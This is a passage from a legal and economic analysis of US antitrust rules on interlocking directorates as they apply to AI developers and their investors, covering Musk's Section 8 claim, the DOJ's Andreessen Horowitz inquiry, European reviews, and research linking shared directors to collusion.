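Suppose a director of a competing developer also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but not on that of the company it controls. The two posts might be legal under the 1978 decision, because the Foundation doesn't sell models itself. They probably wouldn't be legal under the 1981 reasoning, because the Foundation can appoint and remove all the company's directors.

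Section 8 also doesn't cover links between suppliers and customers. If a developer rents computers from a cloud company, an executive of the cloud company can legally join the developer's board, as long as the companies don't also compete. Most large cloud companies do compete with developers, because they sell their own models. Those sales bring the executive under Section 8 unless an exemption applies, while the computer rentals matter only because they add to the cloud company's total sales. The rather perverse result is that a cloud company becomes more likely to be exempt as it sells more computing power, because its models become a smaller percentage of its sales, even though its power over the developer has presumably grown.

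Section 8 would often make it even easier for a chipmaker to share a director with a developer. Suppose the chipmaker sells chips to a developer that is designing chips for its own use. The developer doesn't sell chips, so none of its revenue competes with the chipmaker's, and Section 8 wouldn't apply. The shared director could still learn a lot about the developer's plans to stop buying the chipmaker's chips.

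### Companies with nothing to sell

An AI startup can spend billions of dollars on research before it sells anything. It may seriously threaten established developers, and its board papers may contain ideas useful to them. But the interlock is exempt because the startup's competitive sales are zero, below the $5,440,200 threshold. A New York court reached a similar result in 1966, long before the exemptions existed, when it held that Section 8 doesn't apply to companies that don't compete yet but might in the future.

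Miles and colleagues see a plausible argument that Congress meant the ban to cover potential competitors, and the leading antitrust treatise suggests condemning interlocks between a monopolist and a young company that might challenge it. Neither argument is likely to succeed under the law's present wording, because the exemption for small sales has no exception for promising startups.

This gap matters because links are more common among companies without revenue. Of the companies for which Miles and colleagues knew at least five directors, 23.2 percent of those without revenue had a board or investor-level interlock, compared with 12.8 percent of those with revenue.

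The same problem arises when developers compete for employees. Two AI companies might make different products, say a drug-discovery system and a chatbot, but try to hire the same researchers. A shared director could help them keep salaries down. Nandu Machiraju and two colleagues at the law firm Baker McKenzie argue in CPI Antitrust Chronicle that Section 8 can't deal with this, because hiring is a cost and produces no competitive sales. The ban already applies to developers that sell rival models, because of their products.

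It is also unclear whether Section 8 covers businesses that are not corporations, since it mentions only "corporations". Many businesses are partnerships or limited liability companies, which protect their owners from the business's debts much as a corporation does. In 1983 the Supreme Court observed that Congress chose to regulate interlocks differently for different kinds of organization, which suggests that Section 8 applies only to corporations. Makan Delrahim, who then led the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, argued in 2019, however, that the competition is the same whatever legal form a company takes. No court seems to have decided the question. It matters less for Anthropic and OpenAI, whose main businesses are now corporations, than for smaller developers that could still choose another form.

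Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act might fill these gaps. It bans "unfair methods of competition" and isn't limited to corporations with a certain amount of sales. In a November 2022 policy statement, the FTC said it could use Section 5 against interlocks that the Clayton Act's literal wording doesn't cover. An FTC administrative judge had already suggested in 1979 that Section 5 might apply to interlocks between potential competitors.

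In principle, the FTC could challenge a person who sits on the boards of both a large developer and a startup with no product. But a court might be reluctant to agree, because Congress deliberately exempted small overlaps in 1990 and the FTC would be using a vaguer law to ban what a more specific one allows. The FTC would have a stronger case if it could show that the director had steered the startup away from competing.

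### Shares without a board seat

Section 8 does not cover an investor that owns shares in two rivals but has no seat on either board, though two other laws may apply. Section 7 of the Clayton Act bans acquisitions, including purchases of shares, that may substantially lessen competition. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade, such as price fixing. Both laws require proof of more than the fact that the rivals share an investor.

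The government sued the Cleveland Trust Company under both Section 7 and Section 8. It alleged that the bank's large shareholdings in the machine-tool makers might substantially lessen competition, and that having the bank's people on their boards was an illegal interlock. The court dismissed the claim about the shares in July 1974. The claim about the boards remained pending until the bank agreed to the final order.

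A challenge to Amazon's or Google's stake in Anthropic would face the same difficulty. Neither company can vote for Anthropic's directors, so a plaintiff under Section 7 would have to explain how the shares, perhaps together with the cloud contracts, are likely to weaken competition anyway. If Google sent an executive to Anthropic's board, the plaintiff would only have to show that the two companies compete and that their competitive sales are above the limits.

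Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement, but it applies whether or not anyone has shares or a board seat. If two AI developers used a shared director to agree on prices, they would face much heavier penalties than the director's resignation. Price fixing can be a crime, with fines of up to $1 million for a person and $100 million for a company, or twice what the company gained if that is more. Customers who paid too much can sue for three times their losses.

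## How far has the revival of enforcement reached AI companies?

Two public Section 8 cases have involved the AI industry, and neither has produced a ruling on whether anyone violated the law. In one, Elon Musk and his company xAI sued over two people who had connected Microsoft with OpenAI. In the other, the Justice Department has been investigating Andreessen Horowitz over its board seats at Databricks and Fivetran, which mainly sell data software. No government agency has publicly accused two leading AI developers of illegally sharing a director.

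### The revival

One of the few well-known inquiries before 2022 was about Google and Apple. Two people connected them in 2009: Eric Schmidt, who ran Google and was a director of Apple, and Arthur Levinson of the biotechnology company Genentech, who sat on both boards. Schmidt left Apple's board that August. The FTC said it would keep looking at the remaining link, and Levinson left Google's board in October. The FTC never had to go to court. (During the same period the two companies had a secret agreement not to recruit each other's staff, which the Justice Department challenged separately.)

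The revival began in April 2022, when Jonathan Kanter, then head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said that the division would look for illegal interlocks and sue if necessary. That October the department announced that seven directors had resigned from five boards. Three of them left the board of the software company SolarWinds, because the private equity firm Thoma Bravo had people on both that board and the board of a competitor, Dynatrace. So the department was already objecting to investor-level interlocks in the software industry four years before the news about Andreessen Horowitz. According to the department, the government had ended or prevented interlocks involving at least two dozen companies by January 2025.

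The FTC also brought a case, over the natural gas producer EQT's purchase of two companies from Quantum, an investment firm that backed other gas producers in the same region. As part of the price, Quantum would have become one of EQT's largest shareholders and received a seat on its board. In August 2023 the FTC accepted a settlement that kept Quantum off the board and required it to sell the shares. Quantum was a partnership, and the FTC used the case to state that Section 8 isn't limited to businesses organized as corporations. Three commissioners added that letting a company appoint even an observer to a rival's board could give each company access to the other's secrets.

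In December 2024 two directors whom the Chinese company Tencent had appointed to the board of Epic Games resigned, and Tencent gave up its right to appoint directors or observers at Epic on its own. Tencent owned a large minority stake in Epic and all of Riot, another game company. Tencent also develops large AI models, but the Justice Department's concern was video games.

A month later, the law firm memo *Board Observers Are Subject to the Antitrust Laws’ Prohibition on Interlocking Directorates* (Cadwalader, 2025) predicted that the second Trump administration would continue this work. This was at least partly right. In September 2025, three directors left the board of Sevita Health, which provides care for people with disabilities, after the FTC objected that they also served on a competitor's board.

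All these cases ended with resignations or a settlement, so they are better evidence of what the agencies believe than of what the law is. A company that expects to win in court may still give up a board seat, because replacing a director costs much less than a lawsuit. No judge has had to decide whether the agencies were right about partnerships, or about investors represented by different people on two boards. Musk's lawsuit gave a court a chance to answer some of these questions.

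### Musk's claim against Microsoft and OpenAI

Musk helped found OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and started xAI in 2023. When he sued OpenAI in federal court in August 2024, his complaint did not mention interlocks. That November he amended it to add xAI as a plaintiff and Microsoft, Reid Hoffman and Deannah Templeton as defendants, whom he accused of violating Section 8. Two weeks later the plaintiffs asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continued. Among other things, it would have prohibited interlocks between Microsoft and OpenAI and barred either company from benefiting from confidential information it had already obtained through them.

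Hoffman was a director of both Microsoft and OpenAI until March 2023. The government's summary of the complaint says the overlap began in March 2017, but the judge's order says he joined Microsoft's board in 2017 and OpenAI's in March 2018.

Templeton, a Microsoft vice president, attended OpenAI's board meetings as a non-voting observer from November 29, 2023, shortly after Sam Altman's dismissal and return, until July 9, 2024. The *Second Amended Complaint* (2025), a later version of the lawsuit, says that she oversaw operations for nearly 1,500 Microsoft scientists and engineers and advised the company's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. It argues that she was Scott's agent, that Scott was the agent of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and that she therefore represented Microsoft itself on OpenAI's board.

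The complaint also alleges that Hoffman's partnership in the venture capital firm Greylock created an interlock by deputization. This seems to add little, because Hoffman personally sat on both boards, which Section 8 covers directly if the companies compete. Venture capital firms don't sell chatbots, so bringing in Greylock requires an argument that it has competitive sales of its own.

A bigger problem is that the complaint relies on competition between ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, which did not exist for nearly all of Hoffman's time on both boards. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, and Hoffman left OpenAI's board the next month.

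Templeton was an observer while both products were on sale, but Microsoft's size might have exempted the arrangement. Microsoft's revenue in the year to June 2023, its last full financial year before she arrived, was about $212 billion, so the 2 percent exemption would apply unless more than about $4.2 billion came from products that competed with OpenAI's. Microsoft only began selling its main Copilot for office workers in November 2023, so its competing sales were probably well below that limit, unless a court also counted some of its search or cloud business. The complaint alleges that the sales were large enough but gives no figure.

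### What the government told the court

The Justice Department and the FTC filed a statement about the law on January 10, 2025, a few weeks before the hearing. They took no position on the facts or on whether Musk should win.

The statement goes further on observers than any court had. It says that people can't avoid the ban by calling themselves observers, and that an observer "may be" a director under Section 8 "in certain circumstances." Its example is a company that asks someone to attend a rival's board meetings as an observer because Section 8 would keep out a director. Cadwalader's memo says the agencies believe the same prohibitions apply to observers as to directors. That seems a little too broad, because the example involves a company using an observer to get around the ban, and the statement says elsewhere that whether someone is acting as a company's agent depends on the facts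 of each case.

The idea of treating observers like directors dates back to at least 2020, when two Democratic members of the FTC, Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Slaughter, objected to an observer arrangement between the tobacco company Altria and the vaping company Juul. They pointed out that observers hear confidential discussions about strategy, can argue for the outcome they prefer and sometimes receive key data. But they relied on Section 5 of the FTC Act, the broader ban on unfair competition. By 2025 the agencies were prepared to use Section 8 itself, which requires no proof that the arrangement did harm.

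The government's second main point was that a resignation doesn't automatically end a case. It relied on the 1981 TRW decision, in which the appeals court let the case go on even though the director had resigned, decided not to stand for re-election and sworn to avoid illegal directorships in future. The court reasoned that the company might break Section 8 again with a different director or a different competitor.

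The FTC's two Republican members supported the filing except for its argument about Section 5. In his *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), which Melissa Holyoak joined, Ferguson wrote that he would have left that argument out. The government had included it because California courts look to Section 5 when they interpret the state's unfair competition law, which Musk also invoked. Ferguson replied that a ruling on California law could not affect what the FTC may do under federal law. He also doubted that the filing described Section 5 correctly.

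Cadwalader takes the concurrence as evidence that the whole Commission accepted the position on observers, which matters because Trump had already chosen Ferguson to lead the FTC. Ferguson could have objected to that part and didn't. But he never mentions observers in his statement, which he opens by expressing satisfaction that the FTC was defending Musk after what Ferguson calls a "multi-year war" against him. A case about an observer at a company that Trump's allies were not suing would better test how firmly Ferguson held the view.

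### Why the claim failed

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected the claim on March 4, 2025, without deciding whether observers count as directors or whether Microsoft and OpenAI competed. Her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) is based on timing, because Hoffman had left more than a year and a half before the plaintiffs first raised Section 8, and Templeton had left four months before.

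The decision depends on the difference between standing and mootness. To have standing to ask for an injunction, a plaintiff must face a present or threatened injury when it sues. The question of mootness arises if the illegal conduct stops after that. Courts are reluctant to drop a case just because the defendant has stopped, since the defendant could start again once the case is over. The plaintiffs and the government both argued that the resignations had not made the claim moot. The judge answered that "there was no claim to moot," because the last alleged interlock had ended before anyone complained about it in court.

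The judge had to address the TRW decision, since the FTC had brought that case after the director resigned. She concluded that later Supreme Court decisions, from 1998 and 2000, prevented her from following it here. The plaintiffs could still have shown that a new interlock was likely, but their evidence was mainly interviews in which Hoffman suggested he was unhappy about leaving OpenAI's board. She dismissed the Section 8 count altogether in a footnote.

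Her reasoning is more convincing for the injunction than for the rest of the count. The later complaint asks for three times xAI's losses as well as an injunction, and any losses caused by an interlock remain after the director leaves. Such losses would be difficult to prove, though.

Under the ruling, a competitor that wants a court to break up an interlock between AI developers has to sue while the interlock exists. That may be hard, because private companies don't always announce who attends their board meetings. The ruling probably matters less for the government, because the Clayton Act expressly allows the FTC to bring proceedings over past as well as present violations, and the FTC can start them before its own administrative judges. The FTC has not brought such proceedings over Hoffman or Templeton.

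The same order also dealt with xAI's accusation that OpenAI and Microsoft had organized a boycott by telling OpenAI's investors not to fund its competitors. Altman denied this in a sworn statement. He said that some investors would regularly receive confidential information, and that OpenAI had told them they would lose access to it if they made more than passive investments in a competitor. The judge found xAI's evidence too weak for an injunction. It consisted mainly of three newspaper articles, and xAI had raised more than $11 billion, some of it from OpenAI's own investors. She took no position on OpenAI's real motive. The dispute shows that a rule that keeps a developer's secrets from shared investors can itself lead to an antitrust accusation.

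*Microsoft defendants advocate in US for dismissal from Musk's OpenAI lawsuit* (MLex, 2025) reports that Templeton and Hoffman asked in April 2025 to be released from the lawsuit because the judge had already rejected the Section 8 claim. On May 1 the judge granted some of the defendants' requests and refused others in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motions to Dismiss* (Gonzalez Rogers, 2025). Three weeks later, the second amended complaint included the Section 8 count again, with xAI as the only plaintiff and Templeton and Hoffman still among the defendants. A footnote says that the plaintiffs had removed the claims they were not allowed to amend, so they apparently thought they could still pursue this one.

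The trial did not cover Musk's antitrust claims. The judge had put them on hold while the dispute over OpenAI's charitable mission went ahead quickly, according to *Musk US battle against OpenAI, Microsoft moving quickly; antitrust claims stayed* (Miller, 2025). On May 18, 2026, a jury unanimously found that Musk had brought his charitable claims too late. His lawyer reserved the right to appeal (Fortune, 2026).

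That left a possible second phase on antitrust. In *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims* (2026), Swift argues that three weeks of testimony about fierce competition in AI will not make Musk's antitrust allegations any easier to prove. This is probably true of the claims that OpenAI and Microsoft stifled competition. But the Section 8 claim requires Microsoft and OpenAI to be competitors, so testimony that they compete hard would, if anything, help xAI. Standing and the sales exemptions are much more serious obstacles to that claim.

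### The Andreessen Horowitz investigation

The Justice Department's inquiry was nearly a year old when the press revealed it on August 17, 2026. People familiar with it said the department had made no final decision and might close the case without taking action, according to *The DOJ is investigating Andreessen Horowitz over competing board seats* (Stan, 2026). In mid-November, Gerut and Garfinkle still described the department as reportedly looking into the matter, and mentioned no outcome.

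Databricks and Fivetran were not rivals when Andreessen Horowitz first invested in them. Fivetran mainly sells connectors, programs that copy a business's data from the applications it uses into one central store. Databricks provides such stores, along with tools for analyzing the data and building AI with it, so for years a customer could have reason to buy from both. Then Databricks introduced Lakeflow, which includes its own connectors. The Chinese news brief *司法部调查a16z董事会利益冲突 AI数据赛道引关注* (CFi.CN, 2026) reports that this put the two companies in direct competition, and that the investigation surprised several venture capitalists because the overlap arose after the firm had first invested.

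Section 8 applies whether or not an investor meant to create an interlock, though directors who were eligible when elected get a year's grace. But the overlap might be small enough on Databricks' side to be exempt. If Databricks had total sales of $5 billion in its last financial year, for example, the 2 percent exemption would apply unless more than $100 million of those sales competed with Fivetran's products. Lakeflow is part of a larger platform, so the Justice Department may have to argue about how much of a customer's bill is for connectors.

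The department would also need the deputization theory, since Horowitz and Casado sit on one board each. CFi.CN points out that the firm could set up a firewall, a rule that stops the two partners from sharing confidential information. If the firm counts as a director of both companies, a firewall would not make the interlock legal, because the ban applies even when no secrets pass between the companies. But it could help the firm argue that it isn't a director at all, since partners who never discuss their companies with each other look less like the puppets the court in the Oaktree case had in mind.

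Casado's second link fits the wording of Section 8 more closely. He was also a director of dbt Labs, whose software prepares data for analysis once it is in the central store. Fivetran agreed to buy dbt Labs in October 2025, and the deal closed in June 2026 after the Justice Department reviewed it for months and cleared it without conditions. If the two companies competed at all, Casado himself sat on the boards of two competitors until they merged.

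Stan reports that the department opened the board investigation around the time it began reviewing this merger, which may well have drawn its attention to the seats. Under rules that took effect in February 2025, companies that notified the government of a merger had to identify certain officers and directors. Cadwalader says one purpose was to find interlocks, including some that Section 8 doesn't prohibit. Academic work may also have alerted the department. Rory Van Loo told Gerut and Garfinkle that he and his coauthors first discussed their count of interlocks with the department in 2025, and that one of them went through it in more detail with officials in July 2026. The second conversation can't have prompted the investigation, which had been running for months by then.

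### How many similar cases there are

Fortune's reporters found numerous overlaps similar to Andreessen Horowitz's in board disclosures, securities filings and venture capital firms' websites. Iconiq, Sequoia and Bessemer Venture Partners all had partners on the boards of companies that compete directly or sell to many of the same customers. The reporters didn't say how many of these overlaps would be large enough to break the law.

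The example they examined most closely was Sequoia's board seats at the delivery companies DoorDash and Instacart. Talks between the two companies in 2021 ended over antitrust concerns, but in November 2026 DoorDash agreed to buy Instacart for $17 billion. Lemley, who coauthored the count of interlocks, warned that directors with ties to both sides may encourage rivals to merge, which ends the competition between them. The article doesn't show that Sequoia's partners did this. Instacart's board voted unanimously to accept, and it had an ordinary reason to do so, because DoorDash offered 26 percent more than Instacart's share price before reports of the deal.

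The Justice Department is reviewing that merger, according to Reuters, and the companies don't expect to complete it before late 2027. Lemley said it was "anyone's guess" whether the current administration would try to block it. If the deal goes through, it will remove the interlock, as Fivetran's purchase of dbt Labs did. Forbidding rivals to share a director does little for competition if they are allowed to merge. The department would have to examine how the boards decided to merge, as well as who sits on them now.

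### British and European reviews of the partnerships

Neither the UK nor the EU has a general ban like Section 8. Their authorities instead reviewed big technology companies' investments in AI developers under merger law, asking whether the investor had gained enough power over the developer for the deal to count as a merger.

The European Commission can review a deal if the investor gains lasting control. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can act if the investor gains only "material influence", such as an ability to shape the company's strategy. For the CMA to act, the target's UK sales or the companies' combined market share must also be large enough.

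| Partnership | Authority and date | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | European Commission, June 2024 | Merger rules don't apply | Microsoft had not gained lasting control |
| Amazon and Anthropic | CMA, September 2024 | Doesn't qualify for review | Anthropic's UK sales and the combined market share were too small |
| Google and Anthropic | CMA, November 2024 | Doesn't qualify for review | Google had not gained material influence |
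| Microsoft and OpenAI | CMA, March 2025 | Doesn't qualify for review | Microsoft had material influence from 2019 but had not gone on to gain control |

The Commission published no merger decision on either investment in Anthropic. After deciding that its merger rules didn't cover Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, it said it would ask more questions about whether the exclusive terms between the two companies harmed competition.

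In these decisions, the authorities considered only whether they had the power to investigate, so they did not find that any partnership was harmless to competition. Joel Bamford, a senior CMA official, said people should not read the decision on Microsoft and OpenAI as a clean bill of health.

The CMA's finding about Microsoft is also more critical than its decision not to act suggests. It accepted that Microsoft had been able to influence OpenAI's policy since 2019, when it first invested. The CMA began asking questions in December 2023, years after Microsoft gained that influence, and could act only if Microsoft had since gained more control. It took about fifteen months to decide that this had not happened. Meanwhile, OpenAI had begun to get computing power from other suppliers, which weakened the argument that Microsoft controlled it.

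The CMA's decision on Amazon depended on Anthropic's low sales in Britain. Anthropic has grown so much since 2024 that its UK sales would almost certainly meet the test now. The CMA could therefore review a new investment that gave Amazon more influence, though influence is harder to show when the shares carry no vote on general matters. In the United States, the FTC has published a study of these partnerships but has not gone to court to undo any of them.

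### What enforcement has left alone

The clearest boardroom change among the leading developers during the revival came when Microsoft gave up its observer seat at OpenAI. Microsoft said it no longer needed the seat because OpenAI's new board had made good progress. News outlets had also reported that Apple would send an observer, and then that it would not. Regulators' interest is a plausible explanation for both decisions, but there is little evidence for it. The judge in Musk's case noted that the plaintiffs had offered nothing concrete to show that regulators' suspicions had led to the resignations.

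The agencies have not acted against the shareholdings that connect the leading developers. Most of the investors have no known seat on the boards of the developers they fund, so the agencies have no basis to challenge their holdings under Section 8.

Forcing Horowitz or Casado to resign would change little at OpenAI or Anthropic, because outside investors have no directors of their own there. It would matter more to younger developers, whose investors often expect a board seat. A venture capital firm with a partner on one developer's board would have to be more cautious about taking a seat at another, and might settle for shares and information rights.

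The list of cases also omits any shared directorships that the law prevents. Cadwalader observes that companies usually enforce Section 8 themselves, by checking candidates' other positions before appointing them. When Hoffman left OpenAI's board, he said he wanted to avoid conflicts with his investments in other AI companies, and no agency had publicly asked him to leave. OpenAI and Anthropic may have no director in common partly because their lawyers would never allow it.

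## Do shared directors lead rivals to collude?

Companies probably do collude more often when they share a leader. The most direct evidence comes from a group of mostly technology companies that secretly agreed in the 2000s not to recruit each other's staff. *Collusion through Common Leadership* (Herrera-Caicedo, Jeffers and Prager, 2025) found that a pair of these companies became about 11 percentage points more likely to have such an agreement after they began to share a director or senior executive. Studies of bank loans, supermarket prices and hiring mostly support this, but none of them is about AI.

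### How a shared leader can help a cartel

Rivals that want to collude have to agree on terms, continue to prefer the agreement to competing, and notice when someone breaks it. A shared leader can help with all three.

An executive who calls a competitor to talk about prices takes an obvious risk, but a shared director talks to both companies anyway, so nobody will find the conversation strange. Barone, Schivardi and Sette (2024) suggest in *Interlocking Directorates and Competition in Banking* that a bank can also signal its willingness to collude by appointing someone who already sits on a competitor's board.

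A shared director also has a personal reason to discourage competition between the companies. Economist Roma Poberejsky points out in *Interlocking Directorates, Competition, and Innovation* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) that such a director's pay depends on how well each company does. A price war would therefore reduce the director's pay from both companies.

A shared director may help a cartel most by detecting cheating. Suppose three AI developers each earn $100 million a month by keeping prices high. If one secretly offers discounts, it might take nearly all the customers and earn $300 million a month until the others find out and start a price war that wipes out everyone's profits. If they take six months to find out, the cheater makes $1.8 billion, as much as it would have made in eighteen months of cooperation, so it will cheat unless it expects the cartel to last longer than that. If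 a shared director would spot the discounts within a month, the cheater makes only $300 million, and the cartel can survive if its members expect it to last just over three months. With ten developers, these thresholds rise from eighteen and three months to sixty and ten, which is why smaller cartels are easier to hold together. A shared director can also find out that an apparent breach was a mistake before anyone retaliates.

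A shared director's help is most useful when prices are private, because companies can already read each other's list prices but can't easily see what a competitor charges in a confidential contract. Barone and colleagues make this point about business loans, and it applies equally to large AI contracts.

Boards rarely set individual prices, but they could still weaken competition through the targets they set. Barone and colleagues say shared directors probably didn't coordinate individual loans, since only the largest loans reached the board. They think it more likely that boards set less aggressive targets for the regions where both banks did business. The staff who set the loan rates might not have known why. An AI developer's board could similarly reduce the growth target for one product or the budget for recruiting.

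But companies have many other ways to collude, so a shared leader might add little. Economists needed data to find out, and such data is hard to get because people who collude try to hide it.

### The Silicon Valley no-poach agreements

In the 2000s, Silicon Valley companies did much of their recruiting by calling people who already worked for other companies. They thought they got better employees this way. Jonathan Rosenberg, then a senior vice president at Google, testified that job applicants were, on average, not as good. These calls were expensive for the current employer, which had to either raise the employee's pay to keep them or find a replacement.

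In February 2005, Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, asked Google's co-founder Sergey Brin to stop recruiting Apple's employees. Brin wasn't sure how to respond and emailed Google's leadership team for advice. One recipient was Bill Campbell, who was both an Apple director and a senior adviser to Google. The next day, Campbell wrote to Jobs about his private talks with Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt. Within two weeks, the companies had agreed not to cold-call each other's staff.

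Apple and Google also shared a director at the time, Arthur Levinson of Genentech, but the emails that Herrera-Caicedo and colleagues reproduce show Campbell negotiating the deal. Campbell was only an adviser at Google, so Section 8 might not have applied to him.

Other agreements followed quickly. Google had a list of five by October 2005, and 65 companies were eventually involved. Employees could usually still move if they applied on their own, though some companies also promised not to bid against each other for someone who did. Lucasfilm and Pixar appear to have had such an agreement.

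Many of the companies had an ordinary commercial reason to agree, but some seem to have done so mainly out of courtesy to a shared leader. Schmidt testified that Google didn't want to cold-call its board members' companies. These included Intel, whose chief executive, Paul Otellini, was a Google director, and Levinson's Genentech. A list Apple kept in 2009 gives shared leaders as the reason for its agreements with Nike and J. Crew, clothing companies with which it hardly competed.

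The same people enforced the agreements. When Google kept recruiting from Intel, Otellini emailed Schmidt to ask him to stop it. After a Google recruiter contacted someone at Intuit, Campbell wrote to Rosenberg, "Are you guys nuts?" Google fired a recruiter who had cold-called an Apple employee, and Schmidt, who by then was on Apple's board, told Jobs about it.

Some of them knew they were taking a legal risk. Schmidt wrote in an internal email that he didn't want to create a paper trail that could get Google sued. Ed Colligan, who ran the device maker Palm, turned Jobs down, writing that the proposal was "not only wrong, it is likely illegal."

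The Justice Department sued in 2010, and employees brought their own lawsuits. *Directing the Labor Market* (Begley, Haslag and Weagley, 2024) reports that these ended in settlements worth more than $400 million. The agreements had probably cost employees money well before that. Herrera-Caicedo and colleagues cite research by Matthew Gibson, who found that the companies the department sued offered lower salaries and other benefits.

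### What changed when two companies began to share a leader

The lawsuits made public an unusual amount of evidence about which companies had colluded with each other and roughly when they began. Herrera-Caicedo and colleagues combined this evidence with a commercial database of business leaders' careers. After merging companies with the same owner and dropping those missing from the database, they had 43 companies, which form 902 possible pairs. Of these, 57 had a no-poach agreement at some point between 2000 and 2009.

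They then used difference-in-differences. Suppose that the proportion of pairs with an agreement rises from 1 percent to 14 percent among pairs that begin to share a leader, and from 1 percent to 3 percent among other pairs over the same years. The estimated effect of sharing a leader is the first increase, 13 percentage points, minus the second, 2 points, which is 11 points. The actual calculation also adjusts for anything permanent about a pair, such as having offices in the same town, and for anything that affects all of one company's relationships in a given year, such as a new chief executive who dislikes losing staff.

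The estimated increase was 10.7 points, but the sample is small, and the data are consistent with anything from about 2 to 19 points. Herrera-Caicedo and colleagues had estimated 12 points in drafts from September and December 2024. The Journal of Political Economy has accepted the paper, according to the American Antitrust Institute.

They describe this as a ninefold increase, because pairs without a shared leader had an agreement only 1.2 percent of the time. That baseline averages the whole decade, including the years before 2005, when there were hardly any agreements, so "ninefold" probably overstates the increase a little. Over the full period, 32 percent of pairs that ever shared a leader colluded, between six and seven times the 5 percent rate among pairs that never did. These are percentages of pairs, although HEC Paris' *Shared Leadership Fuels Collusion Between Firms* (2026) gives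 them as percentages of firms.

Only 47 pairs of companies ever shared a leader, so 32 percent is about 15 pairs. A shared leader made collusion more likely, but most of the collusive agreements, about 42, were between companies that never shared a leader during the decade.

Sharing investors or hiring from the same pool of workers also made an agreement more likely, though both mattered much less than sharing a leader. Selling similar products made no measurable difference. This doesn't fit well with Section 8, which would have allowed Apple and Nike to share a director because their products hardly compete.

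The evidence is less clear on whether the kind of leader matters. In their September 2024 draft, Herrera-Caicedo and colleagues said that executives, rather than outside directors, often drove the result. By 2025, they called the evidence for this "merely suggestive" because the estimates change a lot depending on which pairs they include.

### Did the shared leaders cause the collusion?

Every company in the sample had colluded with at least one other company. Herrera-Caicedo and colleagues chose these companies because investigators had looked closely at all of them, so any agreement between two of them probably came to light. A broader sample would have included companies like Facebook, where nobody would have found any secret agreements. The drawback is that the companies in the sample were unusually willing to break the law, and they operated when nobody was enforcing antitrust law in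 hiring and hardly anyone was enforcing Section 8. In a 2026 article for the website ProMarket, Herrera-Caicedo and colleagues say that the effect is likely to be smaller in the economy today.

Investigators may also have missed some agreements between companies that didn't share a leader, which would exaggerate the effect. To check this, Herrera-Caicedo and colleagues looked only at the 57 pairs that definitely colluded and asked whether they did so sooner after gaining a shared leader. The estimate was about three times as large, but so imprecise that the true effect could be zero.

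A more serious possibility is that companies appointed shared leaders because they already meant to collude. Herrera-Caicedo and colleagues can't rule this out, but they give several reasons to doubt it:

- Apple had little reason to plan a hiring cartel with J. Crew, so the shared leader probably came first and the agreement followed.
- Google tried to make an agreement with Facebook, with which it shared no leader at the time, and failed. The wish to collude was apparently not enough.
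- Agreements were most common about two years after a pair began to share a leader. Companies that had made the appointment in order to collude would presumably have moved faster. (A chart in NBER's *Overlap in Corporate Leadership Increases Collusion* (2025) puts the effect at about 16 points after two years and 12 after five.)
- The new shared directors had similar ages and careers to other new directors, and companies usually appointed them to replace someone who was leaving.

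The J. Crew example is the most convincing of these. The two-year delay is weaker evidence, because so many of the agreements date from 2005 or soon after. If several pairs happened to gain a shared leader in 2003, a two-year delay would appear whatever the reason for the appointments.

Herrera-Caicedo and colleagues also argue that the answer matters less for enforcement than it seems, because even if companies appoint shared leaders in order to collude, a ban takes away a tool they evidently find useful.

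Friendship is harder to rule out. Two chief executives who become friends might join each other's boards and stop poaching each other's staff. The method accounts for old friendships, because they are permanent features of a pair, but not for new ones. If friendship was the cause, forcing a director to resign would do little good.

### Prices after rivals gain or lose a shared director

Italy provides the best evidence on prices, because its banks didn't choose when to give up their shared directors. In December 2011, with the country close to default, a new government issued an emergency decree that, among many other things, banned people from holding senior posts at two competing banks. Those affected had until the end of April 2012 to resign. Barone and colleagues say that nobody expected the ban and that the banks' lobbyists would probably have blocked it in normal times. At the end of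 2019, Italy's major banks still had no shared directors, according to researchers writing for Oxford Law Blogs (2020).

Barone and colleagues took loans from banks that had shared directors, in provinces where those banks together had at least 20 percent of the market, and compared them with other loans. Most Italian businesses borrow from several banks, so the researchers could compare two loans to the same business at the same time. Most banks lend in several provinces, so the researchers could also compare one bank's loans in a province where it had been linked to a rival with its loans elsewhere. Neither a business getting into trouble nor a bank running short of money could therefore explain the result.

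After the ban, interest rates on loans from the previously linked banks fell by 0.14 percentage points relative to those from other banks, and by 0.29 points after three years. On a loan of €1 million, this saved the borrower about €1,400 a year at first and €2,900 later. The average rate, including fees, was above 9 percent, so the effect was modest. But the banks' rates also began to differ more from each other, as economists would expect when a cartel breaks down. The banks did not lend less after losing their shared directors, although they should have if those directors had mainly been helping them judge which borrowers were safe.

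This study is probably the strongest evidence that shared directors can raise prices. It doesn't show that the banks had an explicit agreement, since a director who merely discouraged aggressive lending would have had the same effect.

The US evidence covers many more industries but has weaker controls. In *Board Connections, Firm Profitability, and Product Market Actions*, Gopalan, Li and Zaldokas (2026) identified 1,493 cases between 1999 and 2018 in which a listed company began to share a director with a rival. They compared each company with a similar one that had formed no such link. Over the next three years, gross margin, the percentage of sales left after the direct costs of production, rose by 0.8 percentage points more at the linked companies than at the others.

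Companies that do well may find it easier to attract experienced directors, who are likely to sit on a rival's board. To address this, Gopalan and colleagues looked at indirect links, where two rivals each have a director on the board of the same third company. In 2,114 cases, an indirect link formed because of a change on another company's board, so the company being studied had done nothing to create it. The company's gross margin still rose by 0.7 points. This makes luck or good prospects a less likely explanation, at least for indirect links, which Section 8 doesn't prohibit.

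They also used checkout data on 2.7 million products. When two companies began to share a leader, their prices rose 0.22 percentage points a quarter faster in the product categories where they competed than in those where they didn't. Comparing products from the same company is a good way to rule out causes that affect the whole business, such as a rise in wages. But only 52 pairs of rivals in these data formed a direct link, so a few unusual cases could have strongly affected the result.

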